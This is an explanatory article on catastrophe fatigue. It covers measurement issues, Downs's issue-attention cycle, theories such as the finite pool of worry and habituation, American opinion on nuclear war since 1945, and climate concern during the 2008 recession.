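# Catastrophe fatigue and public attention to long-term technological risks

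## What catastrophe fatigue means and how it is measured

Catastrophe fatigue is a decline in people's attention to large dangers, worry about them or willingness to act on them, caused by repeated or prolonged exposure to crises or warnings. The idea matters most for slow or distant dangers, such as climate change, nuclear war or the loss of control over advanced AI, because getting governments to act on them requires holding the public's interest for years, often without a disaster to point to. Writers also use near-synonyms such as "crisis fatigue". An essay in Social Science Space (2020), published early in the COVID-19 pandemic, used that phrase for the tiredness caused by constant fear and repeated warnings, and suggested it as a reason some people were ignoring official advice to isolate. About half a year into the war in Ukraine, Nieman Lab (2022) applied the phrase to people who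 might look away from the war because they felt overwhelmed or helpless, or because other urgent issues drew their attention. That last reason differs from the others because someone who turns from war news to follow a wildfire near home may not be tired of anything.

Interest in nearly every public problem eventually declines, so a decline alone is weak evidence of fatigue. To show fatigue, a researcher has to identify what kept recurring and which response weakened, then give some reason to think that the recurrence caused the weakening, rather than something else that changed in the meantime.

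### Attention, worry, salience and engagement

"Response" covers at least four things, which don't always rise and fall together. *Attention* is how much people read, search, post or talk about a subject in a given period. *Worry* is how concerned people say they are about a danger when asked about it directly in a survey. *Salience* is how readily a subject comes to mind and how high it ranks against others. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, a question Gallup has asked Americans for decades. *Engagement* is what people do about a danger, such as voting, giving money, protesting, complying with rules or contacting officials.

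People can worry greatly about a problem without considering it the most important one, as a hypothetical survey shows. Suppose 1,000 people rate their worry about several things from 0 to 10, and all of them give 9 to the cost of living and 8 to nuclear war. When asked to name the country's most important problem, they all name the cost of living. One newspaper could accurately report that everybody is very worried about nuclear war, and another that nobody considers it the main problem. The results differ because respondents can rate many worries highly but can name only one problem as the most important. Salience can also fall sharply while worry stays the same. If everyone had rated the cost of living 7 and nuclear war 8 the year before, nuclear war would have gone from everyone's answer to no one's without any change in its rating.

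So how highly people rank a distant danger depends heavily on how the rest of their lives is going. George Edwards, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, told National Journal in 2001 that Americans' answers to the most-important-problem question were fragmented, which he attributed to people being happy and not demanding much.

Engagement can also drop for reasons other than fatigue. The psychologist Elke Weber described one, the "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk tend to take one protective step and then stop, presumably because that step is enough to relieve the worry. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) reported that farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one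 of these. A count of protective steps over time would make those farmers look fatigued, even though repeated warnings did not cause them to stop.

### How public problems rise and fade

The best-known account of fading interest is the issue-attention cycle, which the American economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs argued that public interest in a domestic problem rises suddenly and then fades while the problem remains, and that the public and the media drive this cycle more than changes in real conditions do.

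The cycle has five stages. In the *pre-problem stage*, a bad condition exists and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public takes an interest. A dramatic series of events then sets off *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*, when people are frightened but confident that the country can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, *realizing the cost of significant progress*, people learn that a solution would be expensive and that the problem comes partly from arrangements many people like. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams, but millions of Americans want them. During the *gradual decline of intense public interest*, some people get discouraged, some suppress thoughts of the problem because they find it threatening, and others get bored. Another issue is usually entering the second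 stage by then. In the *post-problem stage*, the issue gets little attention apart from brief returns of interest, but most of the agencies and programs that governments founded at the height of concern survive.

The decline in the fourth stage thus has at least four possible causes, and a graph of interest over time can't distinguish them. Coverage of the North Atlantic right whale illustrates the problem. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* (Reamer and Yeager, 2025) recounts that the press paid the animal little attention until the summer of 2017, when at least 12 whales died in Canadian waters and governments promised swift action. By 2019 coverage had shifted to a dispute over what new rules would cost New England's lobster fishery. In December 2022 Congress blocked such rules until the end of 2028, and within months journalists and readers had largely moved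 on, although ships were still hitting whales. This pattern fits the stages, but interest may have fallen because Congress had just ended the dispute, not because readers had tired of whales.

Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. He thought the problems most likely to do so harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not very exciting once the drama has passed. A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet is an extreme case of the first condition, because it has no victims. Reamer and Yeager also point to later scholars who read the cycle more loosely, as a set of dynamics, so that a broad subject such as climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely.

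The level of attention after a peak matters as much as the fall. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in the organization of the US federal government. They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the government founded, replaced or abolished an organization, and found that almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In five areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity averaged 66 percent higher afterwards than before. This indirectly supports Downs's claim that a problem which has been through the cycle keeps more attention than one the public has never discovered. Peaks in this activity did come during or just after peaks in public concern, but the reorganization of an agency is weak evidence of what voters were thinking about, and the federal government was also growing for other reasons.

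In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk replaced Downs's sequence of stages with a model of competition. They treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas" such as the news media and legislatures. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008), which applied the model to blogs, lists limits such as the column space in a newspaper, the number of hearings a congressional committee can hold and the spare income of a foundation. For members of the public, *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya* (Onono, Rutherford and colleagues, 2020) lists money, time and "surplus compassion", along with social costs and people's other problems.

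A problem is more likely to win attention if it is dramatic and fits a society's existing preoccupations, the prevailing politics and the electoral calendar, so its size alone does not decide the outcome. Attention in one arena can also create attention in another, as when a hearing produces news stories and the stories lead to another hearing. Geels and Penna (2015) summarize the result as a hierarchy in which a few problems reach "celebrity status", professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most stay on the margins. An official at Kenya's youth ministry described to Onono and colleagues how the alarm over schoolgirls who gave birth during exams faded: "we make noise and then it cools down and we forget about it". On Hilgartner and Bosk's account, a danger can lose its place in this way without wearing anyone out, if it goes stale while a rival is fresh.

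### Proposed causes of fatigue

The **finite pool of worry** hypothesis holds that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Weber took the idea from the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who published it in 1991. The Association for Psychological Science credits Linville and Fischer with coining the phrase, while the Climate Institute's *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change* credits Weber. Her own evidence came from Argentine farmers, who rated their worries from 0 to 10 in two imaginary growing seasons. When the second season came with a forecast of bad weather, worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, though nothing political had changed. Answering the same questions twice may account for part of that drop. If the hypothesis is right, ratings of older dangers should fall when a new one arrives and recover when it passes,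 even though the survey asks about each danger separately.

**Finite pool of attention.** When people pay more attention to one threat, they have less for others, whether or not their worry changes. This idea was not clearly separated from the finite pool of worry at first. Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind* reports that Weber explained the pool of worry by saying that people don't have enough attention for everything. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) distinguished the two, and its data from the COVID-19 pandemic favored the limit on attention. If attention is the limit, people would be expected to read, search and post less about the older threat while saying they are as worried as ever.

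**Habituation** is the weakening of a response because a stimulus repeats or changes slowly. It can happen even when no other crisis competes for attention. Weber reviews research in which familiarity with a risk makes it seem smaller, so that technical experts rate nuclear power as much less risky than the public does. Experts also know more about reactors, so exposure may not be the whole reason. If people habituate, they should react less each time they hear much the same warning, and more strongly when the warning changes or returns after a long gap.

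The **false-alarm effect** is the possibility that people may trust warnings less, or respond to them less, after earlier warnings that no event followed. It depends on the accuracy of past warnings rather than their number, so ten storm warnings followed by ten storms should not cause it. The essay in Social Science Space did not separate this effect from habituation when it proposed that two decades of crises had left the public both "immune" to politicians' warnings and distrustful of them. Enough warnings could make people immune even if they were all accurate. Distrust should be strongest among people who remember the false alarms, and a warning that comes true should reduce it somewhat.

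**Avoidance of distressing news.** News avoidance means deliberately limiting one's exposure to news, whether sometimes or often. People may do it because they are worried, in which case their attention falls while their worry stays high, and avoiders may be among the most worried people in a sample. The course text *News Avoidance and Fatigue* distinguishes news fatigue, a temporary exhaustion that a break can cure, from compassion fatigue, a gradual loss of compassion under repeated exposure to traumatic events. How long the effect lasts can therefore help to tell them apart.

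Interest may also fall without fatigue, either because the danger seems smaller or because leaders and journalists have stopped talking about it. Downs noticed that interest in the problems behind the American race riots of the 1960s fell sharply once the riots ceased, or at least once the media reported them less. Similarly, *News media coverage of the U.S. social safety net* (2025) summarizes agenda-setting research as showing that people consider an issue more important when the media give it more attention.

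A quiet spell can make a danger seem smaller even to someone who has heard no warnings. In an experiment that Weber describes, people chose between a deck of cards that always paid $9 and a deck that paid $10 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. Of those who read the odds, 72 percent took the safe deck, compared with 24 percent of those who learned by turning over cards for as long as they liked. People who learn from experience give recent events the most weight. A rare bad outcome has usually not happened recently, but when it does happen, they overreact.

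This suggests that, at least in principle, fatigue can be distinguished from a drop in perceived danger by comparing responses to two shocks of similar size and coverage, some years apart. People who are fatigued should respond less to the later shock, but if the danger had merely seemed smaller in between, interest should return to its earlier peak.

### What surveys, searches and posts can show

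A *panel survey* follows the same people over time, while a *repeated cross-section* puts the same questions to a new sample each time. The difference matters because fatigue is a change within a person. Suppose 60 percent of respondents are worried about a danger in both of two years. A cross-section would show no change even if a fifth of the population had stopped worrying, possibly from fatigue, and another fifth had started. A panel could detect both shifts. But people drop out of panels, perhaps the weary ones first, and repeated interviews can change how people think about a subject. Cross-sections are usually the only data available for tracking a whole country over decades.

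*Search data* record what people looked up, so they don't depend on people's memory or their wish to sound responsible. But they don't show why people searched. A worried parent and a student writing an essay can type the same words, and someone who already knows a lot about a danger may never search for it again. Google Trends, the usual source, reports searches for a term as a proportion of all searches in a given place and period, scaled so that the highest point is 100. It doesn't give raw counts. *Social media counts* cover what people post or share. They miss people who read without posting, and a small number of very active accounts can dominate them.

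With either kind of data, it is easy to confuse volume with share. Suppose people write 10,000 posts on a platform in January, and 100 of them are about climate change. In February a war breaks out and people write 20,000 posts, with 100 again about climate change. The share has halved, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but the number of climate posts is the same. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether the question is about what people care about or what they see. As far as anyone can tell, people who cared about climate change in January still do, but a reader who scrolls through 200 randomly picked posts a day would now see, on average, one about climate change instead of two.

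Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, measured both quantities on the social network Bluesky around 28 February 2026, when the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began. They followed the same accounts through four periods of about three months. For each account, they calculated the change in the number of reposts on a subject and the change in that subject's share of all the account's reposts. Accounts that reposted more about Iran tended to repost more about their older subjects as well. Among the 849,032 accounts active in all four periods, however, Iran's average share rose by 2.18 percentage points when the war began, while the share for politics other than the Iran, Gaza and Ukraine conflicts fell by 3.90 points. Iran's share fell by 1.73 points in the following three months.

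Shares have to add up to 100 percent, so when the new war gained share, something else had to lose it. But the Israel-Palestine conflict gained 0.30 points alongside the new war, which is hard to reconcile with a simple contest among crises. By tracking individual accounts, Kalashi and colleagues also found that part of the surge came from people who had previously reposted little about any of the three conflicts. A daily total would not have separated these people's reposts from everyone else's. Repost counts don't measure how worried any of these people were.

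## Fear of nuclear war since 1945

Nuclear war is a useful first case because the danger has lasted for some eighty years, and pollsters have asked Americans about it for nearly all of that time. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* counted about 200 times since 1944 that national surveys had asked whether people expected another world war. Expectations rose when the big powers threatened each other or moved troops, and fell when the world seemed calm. Americans' interest in nuclear weapons also rose and fell repeatedly, with little relation to the number of weapons.

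### Three waves of concern

The first wave of fear followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Many people who joined the peace movement then were hopeful as well as afraid. The Wilson Quarterly (1987) describes a widespread view that such a terrible weapon meant the end of world war. Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, called the bomb the "good news of damnation" because he thought the threat made a world society necessary.

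The second wave was largely about fallout, the radioactive dust from weapons tests. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) dates it from 1954 to 1963. In 1954 American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, with illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. By 1959 radioactive strontium was appearing in wheat and milk. Magazines published far more articles about nuclear weapons, and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) drew thousands to a rally in New York in 1960. The government added to the alarm with air-raid drills in schools and, in 1961, 35 million copies of a civil defense booklet. In a 1960 Gallup poll, 72 percent of Americans favored a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters.

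Americans' expectations of world war rose and fell quickly in the 1950s and early 1960s. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports that up to 76 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years during the Korean War, but only 19 percent did in August 1959. The figure rose to 53 percent in September 1961, after new crises over Berlin. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. No national poll measured fear at its peak, but researchers had surveyed two Illinois communities in spring 1962 and surveyed them again as the crisis was ending. The share of residents who had had the atomic bomb or fallout on their minds in the previous week rose from 28 to 65 percent. By April 1963 only 24 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years.

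Public attention fell sharply soon afterwards. In September 1963 the Senate ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. Magazine coverage then dropped steeply, according to Boyer. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 came to that year's convention. In 1976 Norman Cousins, who had co-chaired SANE, remarked that hardly anyone still talked about nuclear stockpiles as the world's biggest problem.

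The third wave came in the early 1980s, with a mass campaign for a "freeze" in which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals. According to Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982. It was still high at the end of 1983, when Gallup found that 52 percent put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that this share had dropped to 29 percent by 1989.

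The table sets some of these answers beside the approximate size of the US stockpile, from counts that the US government later declassified.

| Year | What Americans told pollsters | US warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 19% expected a world war within five years | 12,000 |
| 1961 | 53% expected one within five years | 22,000 |
| 1963 | 24% expected one within five years | 28,000 |
| 1965 | 16% named war as the most urgent national problem | 31,000 |
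| 1969 | 2% named nuclear war among the two or three most important problems; 63% named Vietnam | 28,000 |
| 1983 | 52% put the chance of world war within ten years at half or more | 23,000 |
| 1989 | 29% put it at half or more | 22,000 |

The American stockpile was largest in the mid-1960s, when the public was losing interest, and had shrunk by about a quarter by the time of the street protests in the 1980s. The Soviet stockpile was still growing then, and by the usual estimates the world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 12,300 for 2025. But the number of warheads is a poor guide to how afraid people should be. The likelihood that someone will use them also matters, as Boyer pointed out, and it can fall while arsenals grow.

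Public attention to nuclear war may also have fallen less steeply after 1963 than it appears. Boyer wrote that 64 percent of Americans listed war as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, compared with 16 percent in 1965. His footnote cites a study of Americans' hopes and fears and a collection of Gallup polls, so the two surveys may have asked different questions. Still, what happened to the magazines and the campaign groups leaves little doubt that attention fell.

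### Boyer's explanations for the quiet years

Boyer did not think the arms race had slowed enough to justify the silence. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and engineers developed missiles that could each carry up to 16 separately targeted warheads. He gave five reasons why the public lost interest anyway, most of which were something other than fatigue.

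His first reason was that the danger seemed smaller. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, even when they restricted little that either side wanted to do. He conceded that people were partly right to relax, because superpower relations had improved and war did look less likely. People who relaxed for this reason were reassured rather than fatigued, even if some of their reassurance was mistaken.

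The second, a "loss of immediacy", comes closest to fatigue. Boyer quotes the financier Bernard Baruch, who warned in 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions" and makes them seem less threatening. But most of what Boyer lists under this heading is a loss of reminders: tests went underground, the government played down civil defense, and studios and publishers produced fewer stories about nuclear war. Between 1954 and 1963, Americans heard about fallout and shelters constantly, and the campaign against testing grew. Their interest faded once the reminders became rare, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if too many warnings had worn them out.

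Boyer's third explanation was the "peaceful atom". By 1973 the United States had 37 nuclear power plants, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had spent years promising cheap power and medical wonders. Boyer suspected that these hopeful images crowded out the frightening ones. This is hard to test, but it doesn't depend on the public being exhausted.

The fourth reason was nuclear strategy, which had become reassuring and hard to follow. Under the theory of deterrence, neither side would attack as long as it was certain of devastating retaliation, so people could take a growing arsenal as a sign of safety. The theory's experts worked largely in secret and wrote in jargon few outsiders understood. Some citizens may have given up on the subject because they felt unqualified to have an opinion. Their poll answers would resemble those of people with fatigue, although the cause would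 be different.

Finally, the Vietnam War and the student movement that grew up around it competed for activists' attention. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the organization dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. This looks like the effect of a finite pool of attention, since the activists still cared about nuclear weapons. Their executive director wrote that SANE would much rather spend its time on disarmament but had little choice while the war continued.

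The dates only partly fit the explanation that the Vietnam War drew attention away from nuclear weapons. Some student activists switched to Vietnam as early as the fall of 1963, but the big escalation came in February 1965, months after the Student Peace Union had disbanded. If the war had only displaced interest in nuclear weapons, that interest should have recovered soon after the last Americans left Saigon in 1975, but Boyer saw no revival until the late 1970s. He thought the student radicals also had other reasons for neglecting the issue. Those who went to organize in poor neighborhoods found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race, and the movement's leaders assumed that the officials they despised were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war.

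Boyer's list does not include ordinary exhaustion, but Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says that some activists withdrew into private life after a decade of struggle. It also attributes the decline to the test ban and better relations with Moscow. Tired activists were a tiny part of the population, but they may have mattered a lot because activists had organized many of the rallies and placed the advertisements that reminded everyone else of the danger.

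### Psychic numbing or reasonable reassurance?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had a darker explanation. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and used the term "psychic numbing" for the way they shut down their feelings to carry on. As Boyer recounts, Lifton then applied the idea to everyone who lived under the threat of nuclear war. To go about normal life, he wrote, "one has to deaden one's feelings about what one knows". He thought people were still afraid underneath, and that the fear affected them in other ways. A little evidence for this comes from November 1965, during the quiet years, when the power failed across the Northeast and many people assumed that a nuclear war had started.

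Unlike catastrophe fatigue, numbing in Lifton's sense doesn't require repetition. A single, sufficiently terrible prospect could cause it. Boyer's main objection was therefore that the bomb, which was there throughout, can't by itself explain why public concern rose and fell, or why Americans marched in 1960 and not in 1970. To resolve this, Boyer treated numbing as a permanent temptation that politics and culture encouraged in some periods and resisted in others.

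Numbed and reassured people are difficult to tell apart because both might say that they seldom think about nuclear war, but they should give different answers about how likely it is. A reassured person thinks war is improbable, and should become frightened again if a new crisis makes it more likely. A numbed person may think war is quite possible and feel little about it.

By that test, the calm of 1963 looks mostly like reassurance. The share of Americans expecting a world war had more than halved since 1961, largely because the superpowers had just been through a terrifying confrontation and backed down. Smith found that even as the crisis was ending, 45 percent of the Illinois respondents thought it had made war less likely, while 28 percent thought it had made war more likely.

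As public concern about nuclear war faded in the early 1960s, some of the people most alert to the danger also judged that it had fallen. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. In January 1964 the *Bulletin*'s editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, complained that the public's concern had not lasted, but the *Bulletin* had just moved the clock back from seven minutes to midnight to twelve. In 1968 it returned the clock to seven minutes and the public hardly reacted, so the calm of the late 1960s is harder to defend as a sensible reading of the odds. Numbing might explain that calm, but so might preoccupation with the Vietnam War or too much faith in deterrence, and these explanations cannot be distinguished using polls from the time.

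Later attempts to measure numbing directly had the same problem. A 1991 survey described by Kause and colleagues asked whether nuclear war was a critical issue, whether respondents tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about it. Only the part about blocking feelings measures numbing. Someone who believed that nuclear war was very unlikely could say it wasn't a critical issue and never read about it, without being numb. Of the 256 articles on responses to nuclear weapons that Kause and colleagues collected, only eight used a validated scale for feelings of any kind.

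*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving. Anxious people may save less for other reasons, but if fear of nuclear war did discourage them from saving, they had not dulled it very much.

### Why most people did nothing

The 1980s are a better case for numbing, because many people then did think that war was possible and expected to die in it. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.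 The typical person therefore seemed to accept roughly a one-in-three chance of being killed by nuclear weapons.

Yet most people said they seldom thought about nuclear war. Fiske drew on Kramer, Kalick and Milburn (1983), who reviewed four decades of polls and found that the typical adult worried relatively little about nuclear war, even though clear majorities since 1946 had believed that any major war would be nuclear. Although 77 percent supported a mutual nuclear freeze, most supporters did not write to a politician, give money, join a group or sign a petition.

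Fiske (1987) argued in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* that the gap between what people believed about nuclear war and what they did about it was not at all surprising. She compared the public to a friend of hers with cancer, who had a one-third chance of dying from it, believed she could do nothing to change the odds, and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, while others said she was in denial. Fiske thought the public's inaction made sense if people were right that nothing they did would matter. Most people also do very little about politics beyond voting.

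The behavior of the people who did act supports her explanation. Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it, although they didn't expect anyone to survive it. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought war was unpreventable but survivable. Each group took the kind of action it believed could help. The typical person didn't believe that acting would help either to prevent a war or to survive one.

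A sense of powerlessness over nuclear war better explains why people did nothing than why they worried so little. People worry about plenty of things they can't change, including cancer, so their feelings about nuclear war may still have been dulled somewhat. Either way, inaction in the 1980s is poor evidence of fatigue, because most people had not been active in any earlier period. Smith reports that even during the Cuban missile crisis, only 11.5 percent of the Illinois respondents changed anything they did because of Cuba, and about 4 percent took any step related to safety or survival.

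How worried the public looked also depended on how pollsters asked. In the Illinois survey, when the interviewer raised the subject, 65 percent said that the bomb or fallout had been on their minds that week. When an open question asked what had bothered them most, only 2 percent of the worries they named were about surviving a war. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) examined this problem in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, at the height of the debate over whether Americans were preoccupied with the bomb or indifferent to it. Both descriptions could be fair, because nuclear war frightened most people when somebody mentioned it, but it usually went unmentioned.

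### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, nearly half the country. Antinuclear groups hoped to recruit viewers, and conservatives called the film propaganda. Social scientists ran dozens of studies on the broadcast, making it one of the best-documented attempts to revive attention to a distant catastrophe.

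Very few people changed their minds about policy. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it aired. They found no transformation in views of the arms race and no new crusade against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaign opposed. Fiske's review cites more than a dozen studies that likewise found no effect on policy preferences.

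The film made nuclear war much more salient, but the effect faded after several weeks. People thought about it more whether or not they had watched, which suggests that the publicity mattered at least as much as the film. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 afterwards. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but it did not change how important they considered nuclear war when asked to compare it with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad. The sample was small, but the Illinois survey had shown the same difference between salience and worry twenty years earlier.

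Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents were less confident that their own actions could help prevent a war and had less desire to survive one. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had seen the film. Stating an intention is easy, however, and Fiske notes that those who contacted antinuclear groups mostly wanted information.

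Americans reacted to *The Day After* more strongly than a public already saturated with warnings would have. According to Fiske, people had bleak expectations of a nuclear war before the film and considerably bleaker ones after it, including about food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Powell raises the possibility of saturation because the sense that war was imminent had been declining since 1982. It kept declining even though the astronomer Carl Sagan had introduced "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and freeze the planet, to millions of magazine readers three weeks before the film. Powell concludes, however, that other concerns, such as unemployment and the state of the economy, did much to shape the response.

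Powell also draws on a 1986 study of high school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, which separated two reactions that a single question about fear would combine. Students high in "nuclear concern" often worried about war, and tended to be interested in government and willing to take part in politics. Students high in "nuclear despair" thought humanity would probably be annihilated, and tended to avoid politics. The two reactions were uncorrelated. A frightening warning might therefore increase or reduce political engagement, depending on whether it leaves people worried or hopeless.

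### Since the end of the Cold War

The subject faded from public life again in the 1990s, but this time reassurance is a weaker explanation. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994), in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*, surveyed 1,301 members of the public and found that a majority thought the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war more likely, as did majorities of two groups of scientists, one from an advocacy organization and one from the national laboratories. In research described in *Americans perceive likelihood of nuclear weapons risk as 50/50 tossup* (2020), Kristyn Karl and Ashley Lytle found that Americans on average put the odds of a nuclear weapon going off on US soil at about even. Some people who answer "50 percent" may simply not know, but the surveys still suggest that the public did not think the danger was over. Even so, the FrameWorks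 Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) reported that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns.

Public worry rose quickly when there was a new reason for it. Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert after invading Ukraine in February 2022. That November, 69 percent of Americans in a survey reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war within five years. This was eight points more than the year before and the highest share since the survey began in 2018. The United States had about 3,700 warheads at the time, roughly an eighth of its peak. People could evidently still be alarmed after decades of living with nuclear weapons, but this does not rule out habituation, which would also allow a strong reaction after a long quiet period.

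Even so, the public seems to have continued to pay little attention to nuclear weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that ordinary Americans know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them, and that this helps explain why their views differ from those of national security professionals. The many social media posts about the war with Iran that began in February 2026 are weak evidence about how much people fear nuclear war, because people can follow a war closely without thinking about a nuclear one.

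The *Bulletin* set the Doomsday Clock at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at two minutes in 2018, the same as in 1953, when both superpowers were testing hydrogen bombs. It was at 89 seconds in January 2025 and 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest yet. The setting now also reflects climate change and new technologies, so it no longer tracks nuclear danger alone. People might habituate to an annual warning in much the same form, particularly now that the hand moves by seconds and has little room left. Press coverage of each January's announcement could show whether they have, provided the analysis accounts for other news that week and how far the hand had moved.

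## Concern about climate change during recession, pandemic and gradual warming

Climate change provides a stricter test than nuclear war of whether threats compete for people's concern. Pollsters were already asking about it regularly when two crises unrelated to climate began, the recession at the end of 2007 and the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. If people have a fixed amount of worry or attention, each crisis should have left less for the climate. Warming is also slow enough that people might get used to it even without another crisis.

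### The 2008 recession

Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who told Pew that there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71 to 57 percent, and the share who called it a very serious problem fell from 44 to 35 percent. Unemployment was rising steeply at the time. The finite pool of worry could explain why people afraid of losing their jobs would worry less about the climate, but it does not obviously explain why fewer people believed there was solid evidence of warming. Lorraine Whitmarsh, a psychologist who studied British opinion, suggested that people may express displaced concern as doubt that the problem is real or serious.

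Unemployment rose more in some places than in others, so economists could test the recession's effect. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, first looked at weekly Google searches in each American state from January 2004 to February 2010. They adjusted for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as a heat wave or Al Gore's Nobel Prize. When unemployment rose in a state, people there searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". The two changes were about the same size relative to the normal variation in searches for each term.

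Searches for "global warming" fell more in states that leaned Democratic, perhaps because Republicans had shown less interest to begin with. Google reports each term's share of all searches, so some of the fall may only reflect newly unemployed people searching more for jobs and benefits. Either way, global warming got a smaller share of people's attention.

Kahn and Kotchen then used two national surveys by Yale researchers, from October 2008 and the turn of 2010. For each percentage point that a state's unemployment rate rose, residents were 3.4 points less likely to think that global warming was happening. They also became less supportive of regulating carbon dioxide and of action by Congress. Between the surveys, the average unemployment rate where respondents lived rose from 6.3 to 9.9 percent. That rise would account for a fall in belief of about 12 points, nearly as big as the decline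 Pew had found.

The estimate is probably too large because the calculation used only two points in time and did not allow for national changes between them. Anything else that made Americans more doubtful in 2009 would have looked like an effect of unemployment. When Kahn and Kotchen did allow for a change common to all states, the relationship was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. They thought this was because unemployment had risen by similar amounts in most states, leaving little variation between them. That is a fair defense of the hypothesis, but it also means that the effect of the recession can't be separated from the effects of other national events using these surveys.

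Kahn and Kotchen's third test used eleven monthly surveys in which Californians chose the most important issue facing their state. The model predicted that a rise of about three percentage points in a county's unemployment rate would more than halve the share of people who chose the environment. But fewer than 2 percent had chosen it to begin with, and this result also lost statistical significance when they allowed for changes over time that affected every county.

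In *Declining public concern about climate change* (2012), the political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal examined more than thirty years of opinion data and attributed the decline to the economy. There were other possible causes. The number of articles about global warming in five big newspapers had been falling since the beginning of 2007, almost a year before the recession started, and in 2009 Congress was fighting over a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. But Scruggs and Benegal argued that party politics, news coverage and short-term weather could not explain why opinion changed so suddenly or why it changed when it did.

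To test whether economic hardship made people doubt global warming, Yale researchers surveyed the same 1,043 Americans in October 2008 and 2011. People in areas with worse economic declines were no more likely to change their beliefs about the climate or their support for climate policies, according to *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, NCEL's summary for state legislators. Changes in people's own finances also made little difference.

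How a respondent's member of Congress voted on environmental bills was a better predictor. When the member's record changed between 2008 and 2011, constituents' views tended to shift in the same direction. The researchers concluded that the public takes its cues on climate change from the parties and their leaders. The sociologists Brulle and Jenkins likewise found that partisan conflict affects what ordinary Americans say about the threat.

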